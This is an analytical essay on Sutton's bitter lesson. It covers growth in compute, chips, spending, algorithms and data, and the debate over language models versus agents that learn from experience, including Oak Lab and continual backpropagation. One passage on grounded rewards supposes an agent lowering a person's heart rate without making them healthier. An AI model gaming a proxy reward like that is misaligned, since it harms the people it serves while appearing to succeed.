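Suppose a team has 30 days and one laboratory, each test takes a day, and one candidate in 1,000 works. The team has a 3 percent chance of success. If an expert narrows the candidates so that one in ten works, the chance rises to 96 percent. Renting 100 laboratories without an expert raises it to 95 percent. Knowledge and parallel testing can therefore replace each other, and a team with enough money can buy parallel testing. A million one-hour tests would take about six weeks on 1,000 machines, as long as later tests don't depend on the results of earlier ones. Extra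 laboratories help much less when tests do depend on earlier results, as when a team spends years following the same patients.

A system can also learn a fast substitute for slow tests. The molecular networks described above, for example, replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Rozanov and colleagues reply that such substitutes need their own training data and never match reality completely, so an intensive search can exploit their errors.

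In one experiment, language models wrote kernels, small programs that run on AI chips. Each model wrote a program, received test results and tried again. In one version, it also received expert hints for the stage at which it was failing. The program had to compile, then run, then give correct answers, and finally run fast. The hints raised the share of correct programs for all six models in the main comparison, including from 21 to 33 percent for the strongest, gpt-oss-120b, but did little to improve speed.

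A control experiment points the other way. The researchers compared a general model with a version that had received extra training on code.

| Model | Correct without hints | Correct with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, general | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B, with extra coding data | 22% | 23% |

Rozanov and colleagues take this to confirm that hints matter most when data is scarce. The result also supports Sutton, since more data helped about twice as much as the hints did, and with that data the hints added almost nothing. General training on code evidently carried over to a task where feedback is slow. But each test in the experiment took minutes, so the case that matters most, where a test takes weeks and there is no similar data that is easier to get, remains untried.

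### Specializing without expert knowledge

*AI Must Embrace Specialization* distinguishes needing expert knowledge of a domain from concentrating on that domain, and the extra coding data illustrates the difference. AlphaZero's programmers gave it no chess strategy, but its chess network played only chess. Similarly, the coding version of Qwen3 became better at kernels by training on more code, without anyone's advice about kernels.

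The paper argues that specialized systems will continue to win because resources are limited. A model that uses all its capacity for one task should outperform an equally large model that divides it among many. Biologists see the same trade-off in organisms, where a trait that helps in one environment often hurts in another. The paper proposes measuring progress by how quickly an AI can learn a new task, rather than by how many tasks it can already do.

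AlphaFold 3 is a counterexample to the simplest form of this argument. It covers nearly every kind of molecule in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, and it substantially outperformed single-task tools in all but one of the categories DeepMind tested. The same physics governs all these molecules, so what a network learns about one kind can help it with another. Specialization should help most when tasks have little in common and a developer can't afford a larger model.

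## Whether the inputs can keep growing: chips, money, algorithms and data

General methods can overtake built-in knowledge only if compute keeps growing, which Sutton expects because computation keeps getting cheaper. But the compute used for leading AI systems has grown much faster than its price has fallen, because companies have also spent more on it every year. Researchers have also found ways to get the same results from less compute.

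### The tenfold rate

Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast effective compute grows by multiplying three growth rates. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times | 17% |
| Spending on compute | 2.5 times | 9,500 times | 38% |
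| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 59,000 times | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25 times | 32 billion times | 100% |

They round the result down to tenfold a year. The factors multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms. On this estimate, the cause Sutton named accounts for only about a sixth of the growth.

Compute per dollar is the best measured of the three. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The long-run rate looks similar to the 49 percent average. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

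The spending figure is an average over a decade, and growth has recently been slower. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion spent on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending tripled in 2024 but rose only 1.6-fold in 2025. The largest training runs have grown faster than the market as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year.

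Algorithmic efficiency is by far the least certain factor. Serious estimates of its growth range from about 2 to 50 times a year, which would put overall growth between 7.5 and nearly 190 times a year.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by the training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a 2023 model needed 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain test score and a 2025 model needed 10²³, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

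Few developers publish their training compute, however, and most tests become too easy within a few years, so there are few models to compare. Comparing just one pair can give an absurd rate of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

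A statistical model can use more of the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023, and allowed weights and training text to become more effective over time. They kept the number of weights separate from the amount of text because total compute alone can mislead. Judged only by compute, a model with one weight trained on 10²⁴ tokens would be as good as one with 10¹² weights trained on 10¹² tokens.

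"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total gain of about 22,000 times. But its estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

Epoch AI's article lists the main estimates, including one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill and two colleagues.

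| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, in the study that put many tests on one scale | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The first estimate covers only pretraining, while the others also include some gains from later training, such as reinforcement learning. The article's best guess is a factor of about 10 a year when all training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though its writer says the guess might change from day to day.

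Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of about 3 to 4 times a year match only by coincidence. Two concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

### A few ideas that grow with scale

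*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used experiments to look for the changes behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The researchers began with a small transformer and replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. Adding published estimates for three changes they did not test (better training text, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token) brought the total to a factor of about 76. The figure of 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger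 than that.

Their explanation is that some changes help more at larger scales. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before the transformer, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. By contrast, a transformer without most of the later refinements improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one.

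They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data, as in Chinchilla | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 times | 12% |

The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it, measured logarithmically. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most algorithmic progress to many small improvements.

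Gains from compute and gains from ideas are hard to separate because an algorithm's measured advantage can depend on how much compute is used. The transformer dates from 2017, but its measured advantage over the LSTM keeps growing as budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything else. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger transformers, each using only some of its weights per token, would appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. The same series would have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, and so would show no annual progress by that comparison.

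The 63 percent figure is based on training compute growing 4.1-fold a year. If it grew only 1.5-fold, the same relationship would give about 15 percent. So some of what the tenfold calculation counts as algorithmic progress may come from spending, and would fade if spending stopped growing. The idea was still necessary, because an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times the compute.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations and the 2023 figures extend the curve by a factor of more than 100,000. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

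### How much comes from better data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that better training text explains most of the gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by pairing model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and training every combination from scratch.

With budgets of 10¹⁹ operations, switching to the newest text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newest design helped as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains overlapped, so together they were equivalent to only about 15 times the compute over six years, or 1.57 times a year. The older text collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the newer one, a trained classifier picked out pages likely to improve a model, so part of the selection was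 now learned too.

These models were tiny, and Patel and Han warn that large ones may depend less on careful selection. The experiment also understates the value of design changes that mainly keep very large training runs from failing.

### Sara Hooker's challenge

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance is weakening. She made a detailed case against Sutton slightly earlier, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), where she writes that the bitter lesson cannot explain why Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B likewise beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion weights scored below the best smaller model.

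Hooker credits better data and techniques that add little to the cost of training, such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and fine-tuning on examples of people's instructions. Hooker agrees that scaling has worked, and suggests that companies like it partly because a bigger model is safer to propose than an untested idea and fits into quarterly planning.

But these comparisons count weights rather than compute, and a small model can use more compute by training for longer. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon used only about 5 times as much compute despite having more than 22 times as many weights. BLOOM trained on only 366 billion tokens, so it used about half as much compute as the much smaller Llama.

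Distillation also requires a teacher model, which takes compute to train. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI notes that the usual accounting leaves out the teacher's compute, which makes software progress look faster than it is. A company can use distillation to make a cheaper version of its best model, but can't rely on it to produce a better one. Filtering text and generating artificial examples also take compute.

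Even after these corrections, Llama-3 8B beat Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, so Hooker is right that compute alone is a bad predictor of performance when methods differ. But the bitter lesson depends on a good method improving with more compute, and comparing a new small model with an old large one doesn't test that.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that one company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, and that demand still exceeds supply. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

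An AI chip needs an advanced processor, stacks of fast memory and a packaging step that joins them. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's packaging capacity and fast memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. Packaging then became easier to get, leaving fast memory as the main bottleneck. The designers have more room to expand their use of processor production, but if that use grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of the 2025 capacity in a little over two years.

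Chips are also limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data from memory. To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights it is using. If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes, so a chip that reads 7 terabytes a second can do this only 100 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. Serving many users at once helps, because each reading of the weights can produce a token for every user.

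Bandwidth seems to be keeping up with computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, accounting for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Electric power

OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. One gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity every year, it would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about as much electricity as the United States now uses on average. The company forecasts slower growth, to somewhat above 10 gigawatts in 2027.

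Power probably won't stop the build-out in the next few years, since developers can complete a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. But power and everything else a site needs do cause delays. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because some outside computing capacity arrived late, according to the Taiwanese news report *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

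### Money

The clearest limit is on spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Most of this money goes to AI, though some pays for warehouses and ordinary computing.

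Including Oracle, the companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its investments from its operations. In a November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the large data center companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Oracle expects its investments to fall in its 2029 financial year.

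Other forecasts still show investment rising. Bank of America thinks the big data center companies could invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be rapid growth, but far short of 2.5-fold a year. If $1 trillion of annual investment grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $98 trillion after five years, close to the world economy's current annual output.

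For a while, the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. To keep quadrupling, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

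### Human text

The supply of human writing doesn't grow with investment. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a fivefold increase in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text. Llama 3 used about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that year that the stock of useful public text was around 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty. If a developer started with 15 trillion tokens and used 2.2 times as many each year, it would reach 300 trillion in less than four years.

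Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learns almost as much from reading the same text up to four times as from the same amount of new text. At the growth rate above, quadrupling the supply this way postpones the limit by less than two years. Patel and Han point out that better selection also has a limit, because most of the collections they tested are subsets of the same archive of web pages. They did not test artificial text, which leading developers already use widely. Systems can also learn from their own experience, which would remove the dependence on human writing if it works broadly enough.

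### Physical limits

Physics limits how energy-efficient computation can be, but today's chips are far from that limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, as the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. A leading AI chip uses around 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would be using over 100,000 times the minimum. Conventional transistors will reach practical limits much sooner, so approaching Landauer's limit would require a different kind of hardware.

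### If spending stops growing

If companies kept investing in compute but stopped increasing the amount, the factor of 2.5 would drop out and effective compute would grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace, which Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take under different assumptions.

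| Assumption | Growth per year | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.25 times | 2.9 years |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 2.25 times | 8.5 years |
| Spending stays flat and only chips improve | 1.5 times | 17 years |

The change would also be gradual, because the chips that companies already own keep working. Suppose companies have been buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year, then hold their budgets constant while chips deliver 50% more computing power per dollar each year. If no chips wear out, the companies' total stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, with annual growth slowly approaching 1.5-fold.

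Several forecasters expect a slowdown of this sort near the end of the decade. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggested that compute growth might slow by around 2029 because of limits on investment or chip factories, and that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, puts the slowdown at about the same time. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" even then, since companies could keep doing research and training new models with a fixed amount of compute. AI systems that speed up algorithm research could also make up for some of the lost growth.

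Sutton's reasoning depends only on computation getting cheaper, not on the tenfold rate. He gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within fifteen years. If compute per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year over that period, the same money would buy about 440 times as much computation.

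## Whether language models are the general method or a detour

Language models follow the bitter lesson in using more computation than any earlier kind of AI, but they use it to learn from text that people wrote. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake language models. Patel thought a language model would be a good starting point for that kind of learning.

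### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton's first complaint about language models is that their supply of data is limited. More text improves them, but people write slowly, and developers may run short of good text within a few years. A system that acts and observes the results can produce as much new data as its computers allow. Sutton therefore expects language models to become another example of the bitter lesson.

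Developers can also train on artificial data, but Sutton called this "a big mistake" in a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. Khurram Javed, his former student, said that people still have to decide which artificial data is useful. Someone who wants a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first need experts to work out what to simulate, which wouldn't be necessary if the drone learned from its own flights. The argument is weaker in mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out the good examples without human judgment.

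Sutton also told Patel that language models have no goal. He doesn't count predicting the next token as one, because the prediction doesn't influence which token comes next. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so the model can't find out during a conversation whether it said the right thing. He also denies that language models have a model of the world, because they predict what a person would say, not what will happen after an action.

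This describes pretraining better than it describes the models people now use. Reinforcement learning after pretraining gives a model a goal, such as writing a proof that a checker accepts, and the checker's verdict is a ground truth. When Patel brought up a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that it had such a goal. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because a computer can calculate the consequences of a set of axioms but has to learn the consequences of physical actions from observation.

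Sutton's remaining complaint is that a language model stops learning when its developers release it, because its weights no longer change. A new employee spends months learning what particular clients want and how the company works, and nobody could have taught all of this in advance. Patel replied that models adapt within their context, the text they can process at one time. For example, a model may abandon a wrong approach halfway through a problem and start again. Sutton doesn't consider this learning, since the network stays the same. However, software can save notes for the model to read next time.

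### Human text as a starting point

Patel gave his own view in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* in October 2025. He expects experience to matter more and more, but argues that reinforcement learning has to start with a system that sometimes succeeds, because one that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

Suppose a proof is 100 tokens long, and a model chooses each token from a list of 50,000. A model that chooses at random has about a 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰ chance of writing that proof. If a model has learned enough from human text to give each correct token a probability of 95 percent, it will write the proof about once in 170 attempts, which is often enough for rewards to improve the model.

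AlphaZero could learn without human examples because every game ends in a result, however badly both sides play. Random text is almost never a valid proof, so a system that began by writing at random would have almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero's success is therefore weak evidence that a system could learn mathematics or programming without human examples, though one might do so by starting with very short proofs and working up to longer ones.

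Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, a limited resource that people needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. He also points out that AlphaGo, which trained on human games, was superhuman before AlphaZero existed. By analogy, language models could reach human-level AI or superintelligence first, even if a more general method eventually beats them.

Sutton had answered this in the interview by saying that, in practice, starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad". "Always" is too strong, because predictions from AlphaFold 2, which has a lot of built-in knowledge, helped train the more general SimpleFold.

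Patel concedes that current reinforcement learning is very inefficient. Each attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long, but a pass-or-fail reward carries on average at most one bit of information, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1 percent of the time. Animals, by contrast, learn from everything they observe. Patel considers continual learning necessary for true AGI, and he expects that if language models reach AGI first, the systems they build will follow Sutton's vision.

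Sutton and Patel disagree partly because they have different ideas of what intelligence is. Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to explain how people build semiconductors. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that Arctic hunters could not have worked out for themselves how to catch and prepare a seal and had to imitate their elders. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two had talked past each other because Patel was thinking of scientists and Sutton of infants.

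Patel's examples are closer to the expert work a superintelligence would have to surpass. But experts also run experiments whose results nobody knows in advance, and learning from those results is learning from experience in Sutton's sense.

### How an agent would learn from experience

Sutton's alternative starts with a stream of sensations, actions and rewards that continues for the agent's whole life. Everything the agent learns is about this stream. For example, it might learn that turning left leads to a door, and it can check this every time it turns left. Sutton divides the agent into four parts:

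- The policy chooses what to do in the current situation.
- The value function predicts how much reward will follow.
- Perception turns raw sensations into a summary of the current situation.
- The transition model predicts what each action will lead to.

Patel asked how such an agent could found a company, when the payoff might take ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. After each step, the agent calculates

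error = reward received + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose selling the company would be worth 100 points and the agent estimates a 10 percent chance of a sale, so it predicts 10 points. When it signs its first customer, its estimate rises to 15 percent and its prediction to 15 points. Signing the customer brings no reward itself, so the error is 0 + 15 − 10 = 5, which immediately reinforces whatever led to the customer. Rewards carry little information, and Sutton would make up for this by having the transition model learn from all the agent's sensations.

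Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The newsletter Turing Post lists four features of the new era: lifelong streams of experience, physical sensing and action, rewards grounded in the environment, and reasoning that need not resemble human thought. Today's models learn to give health advice that human judges like, whereas an assistant with a grounded reward might try to lower someone's resting heart rate. But heart rate is only a rough measure of health, and a capable agent might find ways to lower it without making the person healthier.

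Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. A March 2026 article, *Era of Experience*, puts its first funding round at around $1 billion.

Sutton's own design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that continues until some condition is met, such as walking until you reach a door. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes a cycle of five steps. A baby with a rattle might go through them like this:

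1. Construct a feature, in this case the sound of the rattle.
2. Set a subtask based on it, which is to make the sound happen again.
3. Learn an option that solves the subtask, such as grasping the rattle and shaking it.
4. Learn a model of the option, which predicts what shaking the rattle leads to. Perhaps a parent looks over.
5. Plan with that model, for example by shaking the rattle to get attention.

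The new abilities then supply material for further features and subtasks. Nobody has to decide in advance which subtasks are worth solving, so the design follows the advice of the 2019 essay. Sutton thinks the core might fit into five pages of code, but he has no large-scale example. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he told an MIT audience that OaK depends on reliable continual learning and that "we don't have it yet".

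Sutton overstates how new the idea is. He told Sequoia Capital that no existing system learns a model of its world and then plans with it, but MuZero did so in board games and video games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed argue that an agent should never stop learning because of the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented in March 2023 in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). The hypothesis is that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. Bigger computers don't remove the difference, because the world contains other agents with big computers, and two equally complex minds can't hold complete models of each other. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

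For example, suppose an agent predicts the temperature every hour but can store only one number. It alternates between 100 hours in a room at 10 degrees and 100 hours in a room at 20 degrees. The best fixed prediction is 15, which is always wrong by 5 degrees. A learning agent might move its number halfway toward each new reading. After each change of room, it is wrong by 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. These errors add up to about 20 degrees over 100 hours, an average of 0.2 degrees per prediction.

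The learner's advantage depends on how fast things change. If the agent switched rooms every hour, the learner would be wrong by 6.7 degrees on average, and the fixed prediction would be better. An agent that could store two numbers and tell the rooms apart would have no error and nothing left to learn. A program that never changed its rules could also do very well by predicting that the next reading will equal the last one. Language models similarly adapt within their context. The example therefore supports taking in new information continually, but it doesn't show whether that information has to go into the weights.

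Javed thinks that some learning requires a much deeper change than adding a note to memory. He gave Sequoia Capital the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. Their brains have replaced something that had been true for decades.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. The latter holds that as models take on more tasks, fewer internal descriptions of the world will work for all of them, so large models will converge on an increasingly accurate one. The two ideas are partly compatible, because a model could learn physics extremely well and still not know what a particular client wants this week.

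Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a formal version of the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as part of a larger computation, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose simple rules can carry out any calculation. The agent is therefore always smaller than its world. In their setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But they score agents on their ability to keep changing their behavior in ways the agents can learn to predict, so it is not surprising that agents that keep learning score higher. A model that has stopped learning could still be excellent at the tasks people want done.

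### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Continual learning has two separate problems, and the better known is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many things, so changing them to fit a new example can worsen its answers to old ones. Developers usually avoid this by training on old and new data together, often from scratch.

The other problem, loss of plasticity, is that a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested for it with ImageNet photographs in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a convolutional network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder,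 so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

In an earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. A linear network, which lacks the intermediate layers that make deep learning powerful, also reaches about 77 percent.

The *Nature* paper found the same problem in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every time, although the task had not changed.

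The researchers looked inside the networks and found that many units had become dormant. (A unit combines its inputs into a single number and passes it on.) In a common type of network, a unit that always outputs zero receives no corrections, so ordinary training can't revive it. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a few steps to normal training:

1. Keep a running average of each unit's usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
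2. Protect recently created units until they have had time to become useful.
3. From time to time, take the least useful of the older units and give it new random incoming weights.
4. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.

In a test with a layer of 512 units, continual backpropagation replaced only about one unit every 200 updates. That test added new image categories five at a time. At 100 categories, the ordinary network was 5 percent less accurate than one retrained from scratch, while the network with continual backpropagation had lost no accuracy. The walking robot, trained with continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights, kept improving for all 50 million steps.

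These are careful experiments, but they don't settle much about language models. The researchers could not afford to test one, because a single training run costs millions of dollars. In another test, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, though they still lost some. A simple penalty on large weights also prevented much of this loss. Networks may not lose plasticity over a small number of tasks, and language models are closer to that case because developers train them in a few long phases.

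The experiments also do not cure forgetting. In the test with 100 categories, the researchers kept training on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. Sutton nevertheless told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, which controls how far each update can move it, and have the network learn these step sizes. Weights that hold old knowledge would then barely move. Javed said that developers could use these methods in a new language model, but would have to train it from scratch. If that worked, the language model would also be a continual learner.

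### What Oak Lab is trying to do

On July 13, 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

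The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* describes Oak Lab's first research results. When a standard training method makes an error, it spreads the correction over all the weights involved, including those attached to inputs that are pure noise. Oak Lab's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, learns which inputs are predictive and applies more of the correction to their weights. It found the real pattern in tests where the standard method absorbed noise. The algorithm could plausibly be part of a continual learner, but it is a long way from a working agent.

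Javed admits that the 20-watt goal is impossible with current technology, because just storing a trillion weights would probably take more power than that. The arithmetic is less of an obstacle, since at six operations per weight and 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, one update of a trillion weights would take 2.4 joules. That allows about eight updates a second on 20 watts. Sutton expects hardware to become 100 times more efficient in ten years, so he thinks an agent that ran on 2,000 watts today would put the goal within reach.

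Javed also expects the new approach to perform worse than existing models before it performs better, and says large companies can't accept this because they have products to sell. That may be right, but people whose approach was never going to work could say the same.

### LeCun, Sutskever and Marcus

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, also considers language models a dead end. He wants systems to learn a world model, which Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes as an internal representation that an AI can use to try out decisions before acting. LeCun would build it mainly by training a network to predict a compressed description of what comes next in a video, with little use of rewards. By May 2026 he had raised over a billion dollars for a company based on this approach.

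The idea has had some success. In June 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which they had trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms that planned with it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65 to 80 percent of the time. This shows that robots can plan with a learned model, but only for short, simple movements so far.

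Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that a new "age of research" was beginning. He predicted that making models another 100 times bigger would help but would not transform what AI can do. It is too early to check this, because a hundredfold increase in training compute takes almost three years even at fivefold growth a year. Sutskever still expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to twenty years.

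In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and called for architectures that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Progress since then is strong evidence against a wall but weaker evidence against hybrids, because language models now work with proof checkers and other conventional programs. Marcus and Sutton both have doubts about language models, but Marcus would build in more structure, which Sutton advises against.

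### The record by late 2026

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it made no sense to expect PhD-level expertise from a network that no longer learns. But by late 2026, systems built on language models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, so a network with fixed weights can evidently do expert work in at least one field. Such systems can also carry out long software projects.

In June 2026, Sutton argued that discovery requires a system to generate variations, evaluate them and keep the best. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that purely generative models mainly lack evaluation. This may be true of a model that only imitates text. But developers have added evaluation to language models through reinforcement learning, proof checkers and software tests, and the combined systems have made discoveries. Sutton's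 argument therefore does not rule out language models as part of a system that makes discoveries.

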